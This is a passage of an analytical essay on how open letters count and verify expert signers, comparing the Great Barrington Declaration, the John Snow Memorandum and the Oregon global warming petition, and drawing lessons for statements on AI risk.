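The organisers then made the counts harder to check by taking down the live list of signers. They promised "a static list of verified and approved signatures as time allows". By 21 November 2020 they had not disclosed the names of about 50,000 claimed experts, according to Gigafact's *Have authors of the anti-lockdown ‘Great Barrington Declaration’ shared the identities* (2020). In April 2021, Ioannidis could find names and affiliations for only 443 of the 13,796 scientists, or 3%.

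They could have restored some confidence by checking a random sample of the claimed scientists. If staff had looked up 200 and found that 180 were genuine, they could have reported that 90% of the category was genuine, give or take about four percentage points. This would have taken one person perhaps a week.

Screening doesn't catch every invalid signature either. In 2019 Oregon State University collected scientists' signatures for a warning about the climate emergency and tried to remove the invalid ones before publication. According to The Washington Times (2019), it had to delete 34 more names afterwards, including "Dumbledore", leaving 11,224. They were only about 0.3% of the list, and outsiders could find the mistakes because the list was public.

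### A rival letter without a public category

Opponents of the declaration published the John Snow Memorandum in The Lancet in mid-October 2020. They called herd immunity through infection "a dangerous fallacy" and wanted governments to suppress the virus until vaccines arrived.

Deepti Gurdasani, an epidemiologist, coordinated the letter. Its 80 initial signers had expertise in fields such as virology, public health, paediatrics and mathematical modelling, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Herd immunity in COVID-19 control is a ‘dangerous fallacy’*. More people could sign later, but the organisers had no category for concerned citizens. A later version of *The John Snow Memorandum* claims more than 6,900 "scientists, researchers & healthcare professionals". Signing was restricted, as in the Red Lines call, but by expertise instead of prominence.

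The restriction avoided the problem of people from a huge public group ending up in a small expert one. It didn't guarantee that every signer knew about epidemics, and the early signers included a physicist and an astrophysicist. It is also unclear how the organisers checked credentials. But they published many more of the names. Ioannidis found 3,600 on the site in April 2021 and 4,200 that November, so readers could look up much of the list.

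### Comparing the signers by citations

John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist, compared the 47 original key signers of the Great Barrington Declaration with the 34 people who wrote the memorandum's Lancet version, to find out whether the declaration was a minority view among experts.

Ioannidis used a composite of six citation measures, which adjust for things like the number of co-authors. He counted scientists as top-cited if they ranked in the top 2% of their field or among the top 100,000 scientists overall. He also drew 30 names at random from the 443 scientists on the Great Barrington site and 30 from the first 443 on the memorandum's site, and recorded how many Twitter followers each key signer had.

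| | Great Barrington | John Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Key signers top-cited over their career | 20 of 47 (43%) | 11 of 34 (32%) |
| Key signers top-cited over their career or in 2019 | 21 of 47 (45%) | 15 of 34 (44%) |
| Top-cited in the random sample, without key signers | 3 of 26 | 2 of 27 |
| Key signers with a personal Twitter account, April 2021 | 19 of 47 | 34 of 34 |
| Median Twitter followers of key signers | 0 | 31,600 |
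| Key signers with over 50,000 followers | 3 | 10 |

The differences in citations were small enough to be due to chance, but the difference on Twitter was very large. Ioannidis concluded that, compared with the memorandum, the declaration was "clearly not a fringe minority report", and that "Twitter firepower" may have made the memorandum look like the dominant view.

The comparison shows that both letters had distinguished scientists among their signers. But as the statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians* (2022), Ioannidis measured the expertise of the people who signed, which doesn't show what most experts think. Two letters could have equally eminent signers even if 95% of the field agreed with one of them. Ioannidis found 36 top-cited scientists among the key signers of both letters, while the top 2% of the roughly eight million authors in his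 database would be about 160,000 people. Most of those work on unrelated subjects, but he acknowledged that the great majority of the most influential scientists had signed neither letter.

Critics also objected to the measures. Michael Rigby, in a response published by the journal, BMJ Open, called the study "fatally flawed" for assuming that citations and Twitter activity track scientific quality or influence on policy. One measure, the "Kardashian index", compares a scientist's Twitter following with the following their citations would predict. David Gorski, a surgeon who writes as Orac (2022), complained that the index had always been a joke about scientists' obsession with citations, and that neither Ioannidis nor the peer reviewers seemed to have noticed. Gelman took the whole paper for satire until commenters persuaded him that it was at least partly serious.

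A high citation count shows that other researchers use someone's work, which is decent evidence of standing in that person's own field. Ioannidis used citations this way, ranking people within fields. But the key signers' fields included philosophy, geography, meteorology and toxicology. The declaration depends on the claim that a country can keep infections among the young from reaching the old, and a leading cancer researcher isn't necessarily a good judge of that.

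Citations for infectious disease research would have been a better test of that claim, though perhaps too narrow for the whole debate. The declaration was also about missed cancer screenings, closed schools and mental health, where oncologists, paediatricians and psychologists know things that virologists don't. Citations of any kind also don't show how to weigh a child's education against an older person's risk of dying. Ioannidis seems to have had similar doubts about lists of names. In *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era*, he had argued that such letters have a clear role in ethical and social questions, but that the number of signatories shouldn't decide scientific truth.

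Almost half of the key Great Barrington signers were top-cited, compared with 3 of the 26 other scientists sampled at random, and the memorandum showed a similar drop. Headline signers are therefore a poor guide to the rest of the expert category, even when the rest have given names and affiliations.

### Any science degree will do

The Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine runs the Global Warming Petition Project, whose signers declare that there is "no convincing scientific evidence" that human greenhouse gas emissions are causing, or will in the foreseeable future cause, catastrophic heating of the atmosphere. AIER was promoting the petition by 2001, nearly two decades before it hosted the Great Barrington meeting. LSE notes that critics had also mocked this petition for its false names, which included that of one of the Spice Girls.

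False names were not the main weakness, however. By October 2016 the petition claimed 31,487 signers, all of them supposedly with science degrees. The fact-checking site Snopes gives the breakdown:

| Highest degree | Signers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate (PhD) | 9,029 | 29% |
| Master's | 7,157 | 23% |
| Medicine or veterinary medicine | 2,586 | 8% |
| Bachelor's or equivalent | 12,715 | 40% |

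Unlike the Great Barrington organisers, the institute had a public entry rule, which required signers to have at least a bachelor's degree in an appropriate scientific field. That includes vets, dentists, chemists and engineers who may never have read a climate paper. The petition's own breakdown by field lists 10,102 signers under engineering and general science and 3,046 under medicine. Only 3,805, or 12%, are listed under atmospheric, earth and environmental sciences, and most of those are in earth sciences such as geology.

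Skeptical Science, a site that rebuts arguments against human-caused warming, counts 39 climate specialists. That count is slightly too strict, because it includes only the signers listed under climatology and omits another 112 listed under atmospheric science. Together, the two groups make up less than 0.5% of the total. A degree is a weak proxy for expertise in climate science because it shows what someone studied, perhaps forty years ago, and not what they have worked on since. Even a doctorate in physics usually involves no research on how the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

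Another common but weaker reply to the petition is that few of the people eligible to sign it did so. Skeptical Science's *The tricks employed by the flawed OISM Petition Project to cast doubt* calculates that about 10.6 million Americans had earned suitable degrees since 1970, so the 31,487 signers were only 0.29% of those eligible. That percentage helps put the signature count in perspective, but neither figure shows what people who didn't sign think. Surveys of climate scientists and reviews of their papers are much better evidence, and several have found around 97% agreement that humans are causing global warming.

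### What the petition did to readers

In 2017, two teams of psychologists published tests of whether the petition misleads people. Sander van der Linden and colleagues showed more than 2,000 Americans different combinations of messages and asked them, before and afterwards, what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The messages included a pie chart giving the figure as 97% and a screenshot of the petition's website, with its claim that over 31,000 scientists had signed.

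| What participants saw | Average change in their estimate |
|---|---|
| The 97% chart | up 20 points |
| The petition | down 9 points |
| The chart, then the petition | up 0.5 points |
| The chart and a general warning, then the petition | up 6.5 points |
| The chart and a detailed warning, then the petition | up 13 points |

The petition almost completely cancelled the chart's effect, although the two claims don't really conflict. Even if 97% of climate scientists hold a view, 31,000 people with science degrees could reject it. Participants evidently treated "scientists" as a single group.

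The general warning was that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest that scientists disagree. It preserved about a third of the chart's effect. The detailed warning added that some signatures were false and that fewer than 1% of the signers had a background in climate science, and it preserved about two thirds. This suggests that it helps to tell readers how many signers have relevant expertise, as a well-chosen category would. But the experiment can't separate the effect of this information from the effects of mentioning false signatures and political motives, and it measured only what people believed straight after reading.

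John Cook, who founded Skeptical Science, and colleagues tested a warning that didn't mention the petition. They gave about 400 Americans some combination of the petition and an explanation of "fake experts", people who look authoritative but lack relevant expertise. The explanation used an old cigarette advertisement that cited thousands of doctors. On its own, the petition lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus and polarised their views about the cause of warming, making strong supporters of free markets less likely to accept that humans were responsible. It had little effect on perceived consensus among people who were also given the explanation.

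Both experiments suggest that giving a count of experts can be worse than giving no count if the category is wrong. If the petition had claimed 31,000 members of the public as signatories, hardly anyone would have revised their estimate of what climate scientists think. The researchers didn't test that version, but the word "scientists" probably made a difference.

### Lessons for AI statements

An expert category helps readers only if it is relevant to the claim, the organisers publish the rule for entering it, and somebody checks the entries. The climate petition didn't meet the first condition, and the Great Barrington Declaration didn't meet the other two. The Future of Life Institute's category for the Asilomar principles, "AI/Robotics researchers", is more relevant to its subject than "anyone with a science degree" is to the climate. But the institute didn't publish a definition or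 explain how it checked people's occupations.

That mattered less at Asilomar than it would today. If 1% of the public signers had wrongly entered the researcher category, they would have added about 40 people to a list of 1,797. The same share of those who signed the Statement on Superintelligence would add around 700, as many as the whole launch list. Organisers who want mass public signing therefore need stricter checks on the experts, even if they check everyone else lightly.

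Such checks need not take much work. The mathematicians behind the Leiden Declaration fill in each signer's affiliation from the most recent public job or education entry in the signer's ORCID record, if there is one. An impostor could create a false record, but that takes more effort than choosing an option on a form. For a statement about superintelligence, organisers could require expert signatories to link to at least one published paper on machine learning or AI safety, and print that rule above the list. The rule would exclude some knowledgeable people, but they could still sign in another category.

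Critics could show that the climate petition was misleading because researchers had already measured the consensus among climate scientists, but nobody has found a comparable consensus on AI risk. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research group, ran in late 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of advanced AI causing an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Those answers, now three years old, show a divided field. They don't justify dismissing Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as the equivalent of the petition's vets and engineers, or claiming that the two speak for AI researchers in the way that a climate scientist can speak for other climate scientists.

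Relevant experts are also harder to identify in AI than in climate science. Climate scientists can test their theories against more than a century of temperature records. AI researchers who sign a statement about superintelligence are predicting the behaviour of systems that nobody has built, and someone who is excellent at building today's models may not be especially good at making such predictions.
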